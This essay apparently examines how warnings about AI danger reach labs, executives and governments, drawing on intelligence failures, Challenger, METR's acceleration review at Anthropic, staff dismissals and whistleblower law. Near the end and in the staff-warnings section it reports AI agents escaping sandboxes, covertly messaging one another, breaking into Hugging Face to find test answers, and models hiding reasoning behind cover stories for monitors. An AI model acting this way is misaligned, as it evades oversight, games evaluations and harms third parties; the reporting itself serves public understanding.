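The doubters mostly accepted that the troops were there. Commercial satellite companies were publishing photographs of the camps, so anyone could confirm that part of the warning. They disputed whether President Vladimir Putin intended to use the troops, and additional secret documents might not have persuaded officials who thought an invasion would be irrational. Similarly, a minister who believes AI progress is about to slow down may read a lab's confidential test results and still not expect the next model to be dangerous.

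Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, addressed the Iraq problem directly at the UN Security Council on 17 February 2022. He acknowledged that people remembered earlier failures, described the steps Russia would take before attacking Ukraine, and said the United States would gladly accept criticism if no invasion came. People without access to the intelligence could check his predictions within weeks. Russia invaded on 24 February. But many US officials were badly wrong in expecting Kyiv to fall within days, so even a source whose last warning was right needs evidence for its next claim.

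The encryption warning has no comparable date. If the switch goes well and nobody breaks into anything, the public may never find out how serious the weaknesses were unless the labs eventually publish them.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A lab that can't publish its evidence can let an outsider examine it and report back. After Anthropic published survey results on how much more productive Mythos made its staff, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to explain its reasoning, even if it had to redact some of the evidence, and suggested that a third party interview the staff.

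The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

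METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. For Anthropic's models, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

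Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

METR also guessed, though it was very unsure, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Some news reports were less careful. The opening sentence of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning well-specified tasks.

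Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After reading METR's findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed that threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

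Brinsa recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought an overall figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

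The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers needed to know that the true figure might already be above two. Like the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which omitted its doubts about whether the danger was real, Anthropic's public version omitted some of its doubts about whether the speed-up was still below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

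METR had criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

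Outsiders reading the February report could not have found the miscounted answer without the survey data. For the same reason, they can't check METR's own November work for similar mistakes.

### Can outsiders trust the reviewer?

METR has interests too. It says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. A reviewer who embarrasses a lab may lose that access. People who choose to work on AI risk may also be inclined to find it. In August METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That should make it less dependent on any one lab's goodwill, but it still needs a lab's permission to see the lab's private data.

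There are good reasons to trust METR's November finding anyway. METR has publicly contradicted the company that gave it access. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and a conclusion that surprises the investigators is less likely to come from their own bias.

The rules of access matter as much as the reviewer's character. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential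 information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to that of examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners have the legal power to demand documents, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. An evaluator inside a lab also depends on staff being willing to talk, and they may be less willing since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

Labs have legitimate reasons to limit access. Every outsider who holds a lab's secrets is another possible route for thieves, and a lab that gave six organisations full access would be taking a real risk. METR, for example, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

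Delays deserve more suspicion than redactions because readers can see a blacked-out paragraph but can't see a report that is waiting for permission to be published. If a lab asks for a three-month delay and releases a new model in the second month, the warning about that model will arrive too late to affect the release. Evaluators could reduce the problem by announcing when they have finished an assessment and how long the lab has asked them to wait.

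### What can a reader infer from a redacted report?

Some of METR's conclusions depend more on the hidden evidence than others. Public test scores substantially support the estimate that progress has roughly doubled. METR's overall figure of about 2 is close to the 1.9 from the public index, so the hidden evidence evidently did not contradict the index. That evidence may have made METR more willing to set aside the lower figure of 1.4.

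Readers are much less able to judge for themselves how much of the acceleration is due to AI, or whether it will continue. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various possible bottlenecks. Yet a government deciding whether to act in 2027 needs that part most, because the speed-up is far less alarming if it is about to hit a bottleneck.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the information could accelerate other developers, is a small clue to what was withheld. Such information presumably describes methods that work, so the hidden evidence probably includes some real gains. But that doesn't mean every redaction hides something terrifying. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

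The November redactions stand out as heavy compared with those in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That report, from the spring of 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the text said so. But it was about whether AI agents inside the companies might go rogue, and a lab has stronger commercial reasons to hide how it makes its research faster.

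Mowshowitz argues that METR's findings should have surprised nobody, because people inside the labs had long said that their private information pointed to rapid progress. This is partly right, since a reader who can guess what the withheld evidence shows should already be acting on that guess. But the insiders could be suspected of promoting their companies, and METR's confirmation removes much of that suspicion. METR also drew on internal data that outsiders lacked. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

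More people could see the full version without Anthropic publishing it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A second group of evaluators could examine the same evidence before seeing METR's conclusions. If both groups reached similar estimates, readers would have less reason to worry that METR had misjudged ambiguous data, although both might still be missing something Anthropic had not shown them.

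Secrets about AI research also lose their value to competitors quickly, so a lab could agree to release the redacted passages after, say, eighteen months. In the meantime it could publish a digital fingerprint of the full text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word, so that readers could later confirm they were seeing the original. The release would come too late for decisions about the current models, but METR and Anthropic would both know that people would eventually check their work.

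## How do warnings reach executives inside an AI company?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. The boosters were built in sections, and rubber O-rings had to seal the joints against hot gas in the first moments after ignition. Overnight temperatures were forecast to fall well below freezing, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest launch so far.

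Managers at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters objected by telephone that the data did not support Thiokol's recommendation against launching. Thiokol's managers then asked to confer privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, the company reversed its recommendation. In the page it faxed to NASA, it acknowledged that the seals would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight, called the temperature data "not conclusive", and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

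### What the charts left out

The engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts. Their best evidence came from the 53-degree launch, on which a lot of soot had blown past the first seal. But the charts also included a 75-degree launch on which soot had got past a seal, so the managers could reasonably ask whether cold was the cause. Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected the used boosters, knew that the soot from the cold launch was much blacker, which suggested a worse leak. But he couldn't put a number on the difference, and NASA expected numbers at its reviews.

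The charts left out the flights whose seals came back undamaged. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, later added them. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damaged seals was less than half a percent. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission already knew which pattern to look for.

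Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued that a good chart could have stopped the Challenger launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers lacked some of the temperatures needed for such a chart. Even a perfect chart could not have proved that the seals would fail at about 30 degrees, since nobody had launched a shuttle with seals that cold.

### How the damage became normal

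The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision back several years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The design allowed for no damage to the seals. When engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they calculated that a seal could lose that much rubber and still work, so they accepted it. Each safe return then became a reason to accept the same damage again, or slightly more. In 1985, after hot gas burned through one of the primary seals, NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar for flight after flight.

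Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account the managers were mostly following the rules, which is more worrying for other organisations than if they had been reckless. The engineers had taken part too, repeatedly signing off on damaged seals, and now had to explain why the same kind of damage was a reason to stop.

California made a partly similar allegation about OpenAI when it sued the company in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims, and they leave open whether staff ignored the signs or missed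 them. Staff may have ignored the signs because they had grown used to them, as NASA did, but if they missed the signs, they needed better monitoring, and a more open debate would not have helped.

The habit begins with near misses. When a model finds a hole in its sandbox but stops there, as OpenAI's earlier models did, the lab can record a successful containment, much as NASA recorded that an eroded seal had held.

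### Who has to prove what?

Boisjoly testified that contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that this time the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. Nobody could prove that from the available data, and the managers treated the lack of proof as grounds to launch.

Reversing the burden of proof completely would not work for AI. Nobody can prove that a model is safe, so a lab that required such proof would never release one. If it instead held back only models proven dangerous, it would release nearly everything. An action threshold avoids both extremes, as long as executives choose it before they know which release it will delay. If NASA had agreed beforehand never to launch at temperatures outside its experience, the Thiokol engineers would have needed only a weather forecast to justify a delay. Executives also need to decide in advance what happens if the tests are inconclusive,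 as Anthropic had done before it released Claude Opus 4.

### What a warning loses on the way up

NASA's most senior launch officials did not know about the argument with Thiokol. The managers involved considered it settled at their level, so they did not report it. A lab executive may likewise approve a release without learning that anyone objected.

Warnings often reach the top in a weaker form. After a piece of foam hit the shuttle Columbia's wing during its launch in 2003, engineers briefed managers with a slide whose title said that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning a margin of safety. They noted in small type near the bottom that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests. The managers decided that the strike was not dangerous, and Columbia broke up on its return. The accident board found that engineers who wanted photographs of the wing had again been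 expected to prove that the situation was unsafe.

Managers also soften bad news, often without meaning to deceive anyone. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed in 1970 that people pass on good news more readily than bad, even when the bad news isn't their fault. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

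Much smaller changes can alter a decision if several managers make them. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 9.5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and the threshold for delaying it is 4 percent, as in the earlier example. If three managers in turn find the estimate a little alarmist and reduce it by a third, it falls to 6.3 percent, then 4.2, then 2.8. The estimate is now below the threshold, so the chief executive will release the model.

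Executives can agree about a danger because they have discussed only what they all already know. Garold Stasser and William Titus found in 1985 that groups choosing between candidates talked mainly about information every member had, and often overlooked facts that only one person knew. If five executives have all read the same summary of a test, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the test itself. An executive could learn more by asking each of the others, before the meeting, how probable they think the danger is and the main reason that estimate might be wrong.

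### Can an organisation arrange its own dissent?

Intelligence services have tried several ways of bringing disagreement to leaders' attention. US intelligence estimates record the objections of individual agencies, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq did, but nobody is required to answer them.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, goes further by letting diplomats write past their superiors to the department's leadership, who are supposed to reply. In July 2021 about two dozen staff at the American embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government might soon collapse. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, read their cable and said the department was already doing some of what they proposed. Kabul fell in mid-August, and the evacuation was still chaotic. The warning had reached the right person, but with very little time left to act on it.

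After its failure in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up an office to argue against its own assessments. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, describes how the office's experienced officers write papers that contradict the prevailing view and send them directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. In the weeks before Hamas attacked in October 2023, the service kept its assessment of Hamas even though the head of the office reportedly warned that a conflict might be near, but one failure does not show that the office is useless.

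In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to think more widely and come up with more original ideas. Devil's advocates were less persuasive, and tended to prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in 2002 with groups of employees and managers, who looked for evidence in a less one-sided way when they really disagreed. Assigned dissent is probably still better than none. Charles Schwenk reviewed earlier experiments in 1990 and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation.

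These were short exercises with little at stake, whereas a real dissenter has to keep working with the people who lost the argument. Still, the results suggest that a lab should first look for an employee who actually believes a model is dangerous, and give that person time to prepare and a place at the meeting. If it finds no one, it can appoint a colleague to argue that position.

Red teams, which play the adversary, can produce a result instead of an opinion, but the organisation has to accept the result. In an American war game in 2002, the retired general commanding the enemy side used small boats and missiles to sink much of the US fleet. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what that side could do next. AI labs routinely ask red teams to attack their models. They could also ask one to attack the written argument that a model is safe to release, and decide beforehand who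 must respond if it finds a flaw.

### The staff warnings of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The Axios article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

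An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with part of the criticism, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

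The number of sources is weak evidence of danger. The two companies employ thousands of people, so a reporter could probably find two dozen worried ones whether or not the models were dangerous. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the safety staff or most of the company. The claim about cover stories is more useful because outside evaluators could check it by comparing what a model writes in its reasoning with what it does.

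These worries have evidently reached the executives. Mills notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. As in the summer of 2001, the leaders have heard a general warning, but it is unclear who has to act on it. Staff could make a decision easier by tying the warning to a specific model, test and date.

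### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A lab's staff will only give such warnings if they think it is safe to do so. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust their work required (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not publish details. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

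The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had been given this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, when she opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, and he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also deny leaking information to the press about a model that was harder to monitor.

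Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A lab must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. But the effect on the remaining staff depends less on who is right than on whether they know what the offence was. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator would get them fired, cautious ones will avoid them all. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such guidance would be valuable even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

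They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work, since it made an agreement with METR in November. It is harder to find out whether METR's interviewees now speak less freely.

### Routes past the executives

Employees who can't persuade their managers can go to the board, which can overrule or replace a chief executive. But directors get most of their information from the executives they oversee, and they must be able to explain their decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid and gave few details. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that acts on a danger it cannot demonstrate should expect the same demand for evidence as the employees who raised the warning.

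Outside evaluators offer another route, but the lab decides how much access they get. The law provides a third route. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents and protects some employees who report dangers. The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act.

| Legal route | Who can use it | What the person or company must have |
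|---|---|---|
| SB 53, anonymous channel inside a large developer | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A good-faith belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it broke the act |
| SB 53, protected report to a manager, the attorney general or a federal authority | The same staff | Reasonable cause to believe the same |
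| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | Reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law, including SB 53 |
| SB 53, incident report to the state | The developer | An incident that has already happened |
| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Reasonable grounds to believe that a breach of the AI Act has happened or is very likely |

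None of the whistleblower routes requires proof. The difficulty with SB 53 is that the employee must believe there is a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. This means a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, warns that this bar is high and hard to calculate, and may discourage reporting.

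An evaluator with a 9.5 percent estimate for a biological capability could make a respectable case that the danger is specific and substantial, though the act sets no percentage. An employee who merely suspects that the next model will be deceptive would have a much weaker case. That employee could still use the anonymous channel, which requires only good faith, and directors must see its reports at least once a quarter. But LawAI points out that if the employee is identified and the company retaliates, an employee who had good faith but not reasonable cause may have no claim under this part of the law.

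The protection also depends on whom an employee tells. FindLaw's text of the statute does not list METR or other private evaluators as permitted recipients, so SB 53 would not obviously protect someone whose employer objected to a conversation with METR. The law also does not protect the evaluators themselves or, in most cases, contractors. It does help employees who qualify, because once they show in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large lab.

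Companies have a narrower duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents that qualify involve harm that has already occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A suspected capability does not count as an incident. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, which could include an unproved concern if the company chose to describe it frankly. LawAI notes that even then, the office that receives the reports has no clear power to make a company change course, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

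The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees and contractors who report reasonable suspicions of a likely breach. It also allows people to go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But the concern must still involve a breach of the law, and it is doubtful that the directive could do much for an employee in San Francisco fired by an American company.

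Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes new Californian laws on independent AI audits. Federal law still had no whistleblower protection designed for AI staff in August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, urged Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. They observe that ordinary whistleblower law did little for the 13 current and former lab employees who asked for a "right to warn" in 2024, because the risks they feared were not illegal.

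SB 53 partly gets around that problem by making a large developer's promises enforceable. The company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and not make materially misleading statements about the risk. An employee who can't show that a model is dangerous may still be able to show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, or told the public that an inconclusive result was reassuring. Any employee can report either under California's general whistleblower law, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. The AI Act helps in a similar way in Europe, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess possible systemic risks, and a failure to assess a risk is much easier to document than the risk itself.

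## What makes governments and companies act before harm has occurred?

The law can protect people who give warnings, but it can't make anyone act on them. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and many later disasters, commentators claimed that leaders had ignored good early warnings. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist, suspected that this was too simple, and his team's findings challenge accounts that mainly blame leaders for lacking the will to act (*When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, King's College London, 2019).

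*Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) examined how three governments and three international organisations handled warnings about Rwanda, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It found that earlier writers had overestimated how many real warnings leaders received and underestimated how hard it is to persuade leaders.

### Why leaders listen to some warnings

Senior officials constantly receive warnings, usually with a request for money attached, so they look for what the person warning them stands to gain, as Meyer wrote in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020). Experts, who seldom receive warnings, judge a claim by its evidence. An evaluator who brings a minister a careful analysis of a model may have to start by explaining who pays for the evaluator's work.

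People whose warnings got through tended to know the decision-makers personally, share their political outlook, and understand what else they had to deal with. They also tended to have been right before and to accept some risk to their careers. In 2004 Mukesh Kapila, a senior UN official in Sudan, went on BBC radio to warn about Darfur. In 2020 the US Navy removed Captain Brett Crozier from command after he sent too many people an outspoken message about the coronavirus on his aircraft carrier.

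A minister will more readily believe an adviser who shares their outlook, but that adviser is also more likely to have the same blind spots.

Leaders compare a new danger with the last one they remember. Many European officials in early 2020 recalled that critics had accused Britain of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. Leaders also respond to consequences they already care about. One of the most successful conflict warnings that Meyer's team found described how the violence would affect evangelical Christians, an important group of voters at home. Someone warning a health minister about AI-assisted hacking might similarly estimate how many operations hospitals would have to cancel.

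It also helps to offer the decision-maker something to do. Meyer thinks Imperial College London's model of the pandemic impressed ministers partly because it projected the deaths under several different policies. But warners can lose credibility by proposing measures that leaders consider impossible, and in early 2020 British officials considered a lockdown inconceivable. A minister may stop listening to someone who proposes stopping AI development worldwide. A smaller request, such as asking a lab to disconnect its test models from the internet, can be met the same day. Meyer still wants warners to push for more options sometimes, because the measures that look feasible today may not be enough.

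Four conflicts are too few to show how much each of these factors matters, especially since trusted sources often have better evidence too. The advice also helps people whose warnings are wrong as much as those whose warnings are right. For example, knowing the president personally could have made the defector's false claims about Iraq's mobile laboratories more persuasive.

Sherman Kent, the CIA veteran who tried to standardise the language of probability, considered a warning complete only when the recipient had heard it, believed it and acted on it, at least by calling colleagues together to discuss it. He told analysts not to warn about events expected this afternoon, which is too late, or next year, which is too early. Davis's *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* draws on Kent's notes for lectures he gave to trainee analysts in the early 1970s.

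How early to warn about an AI danger depends on how long the precaution takes. A year before the expected harm is too early to ask a lab to disconnect a test model, which can be done quickly, but a hospital may need more than a year to replace its computer systems.

Kent also reminded analysts that a warning creates work. Even a minor crisis in a small country could occupy about 100 officials with meetings, cables and contingency plans. Analysts dread missing something, so they tend to warn too often, and policymakers know this and discount the warnings. His main remedy was for analysts and policymakers to talk more.

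### How close should analysts stand to policymakers?

Analysts who talk more with policymakers may start telling them what they want to hear, a danger Kent had described in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. He thought it was a greater danger for analysts to work so far from policymakers that they didn't know what policymakers needed. But he could see no cure for analysis that had been changed to fit a boss's wishes, so he wanted intelligence units to stay administratively separate and to keep asking policymakers for guidance.

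Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the CIA's Latin American branch, attacked this arrangement in a review the same year. He complained that intelligence officers treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and saw their job as reading it out. Kendall wanted them to help elected leaders change what would happen. For example, he thought they should identify the factors that would decide whether General de Gaulle took power, and explain how the United States could influence them, rather than predict that he would take power in six months.

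Kendall's advice suits AI well, because a lab has far more control over its next model than Washington had over French politics. "Our next model will probably help novices make a virus" is the kind of prediction he disliked. He would have preferred to hear that the risk depends on things an executive can change: what virology the lab includes in the training data, how well it screens requests and who gets access.

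Kent and Kendall may never have had much of a debate. Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, found little sign that Kent took notice of Kendall's review, and thought Kendall's views were well outside the mainstream. But their disagreement continued in practice. By the 1960s Kent was warning that analysts who mixed with policymakers would "serve power rather than truth". In the 1980s Robert Gates, then head of analysis at the CIA, took the opposite view, complaining that his analysts knew how every government worked except their own. Experienced analysts on Davis's training course quoted Kent against this view.

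The Cuban missile crisis shows what can happen when analysts and policymakers think too much alike. In September 1962 an American intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed, but he was away and had little beyond intuition to offer. The government's four leading experts on the Soviet Union later told Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, that they had believed it at the time. The analysts had not slanted the estimate to please anyone, but they and the policymakers had reached the same plausible conclusion, so neither group had much reason to recheck it.

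Davis's compromise was to let analysts join a policy team briefly, even for a day, as long as nobody presented their work there as an intelligence assessment. A lab could similarly lend an evaluator to the team preparing a release and have a different evaluator sign the assessment of the model. This may be hard to arrange in a small testing team.

### Do leaders wait for a warning shot?

Many people who work on AI policy expect leaders to act only after a warning shot, meaning a limited harm or near miss that shows a larger danger is real. Past disasters give this idea mixed support.

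In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Other governments studied the accident but signed no new treaty. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, fallout spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it before the Soviet government disclosed the accident. Within five months countries agreed on two conventions, one on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and one on providing help.

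Governments could act that fast after Chernobyl because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. The Soviet Union was a member, and the agency had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding action plan.

Governments took longer to protect the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in fridges and spray cans could destroy it, and for a decade the chemical industry fought regulation. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the UN's environment agency had done the diplomatic preparation, and the largest manufacturer, DuPont, had come to expect profits from substitutes. The treaty also let countries begin with modest cuts and deepen them later.

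Covid-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl but led to a slower and weaker agreement. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic treaty they adopted in 2025. The treaty has no means of enforcement, the United States stayed out, and negotiators did not settle the rules for sharing pathogen samples. Governments also argued about where the virus had come from, whereas the source of Chernobyl's fallout was clear.

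The size of a disaster evidently does not determine the response. Governments seem to agree more readily when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a suitable institution already exists, and powerful interests can accept the remedy. This pattern deserves only moderate trust, because it is easy to find one afterwards in a handful of famous cases. If it holds, the outlook for an AI treaty is poor, because no other international body has the International Atomic Energy Agency's mix of technical expertise and diplomatic standing.

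A useful warning shot may also never come. The incident would have to happen early enough, clearly involve AI, shock people, and make them want restraint. An engineered pandemic would shock people, but investigators might never learn that a chatbot had helped. An attack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but people are growing used to cyberattacks, and governments might respond by buying more AI for defence.

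This argument's strongest proponents want to halt the development of superhuman AI, so they consider better defences a failed response, though someone who thinks resilience is enough would disagree. Both should agree that relying on learning from a disaster is reckless, because the first one might leave too little time to respond.

### The incidents of July to October 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested these ideas. In May, OpenAI models in training began leaving one another messages in a shared software store and found ways onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered. They had the system rebuilt, and testing resumed.

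The agents soon got out again, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion.

OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July. A week later, it named the software its models had exploited to reach the internet (Fortune, 2026). It published its full technical report on 26 August.

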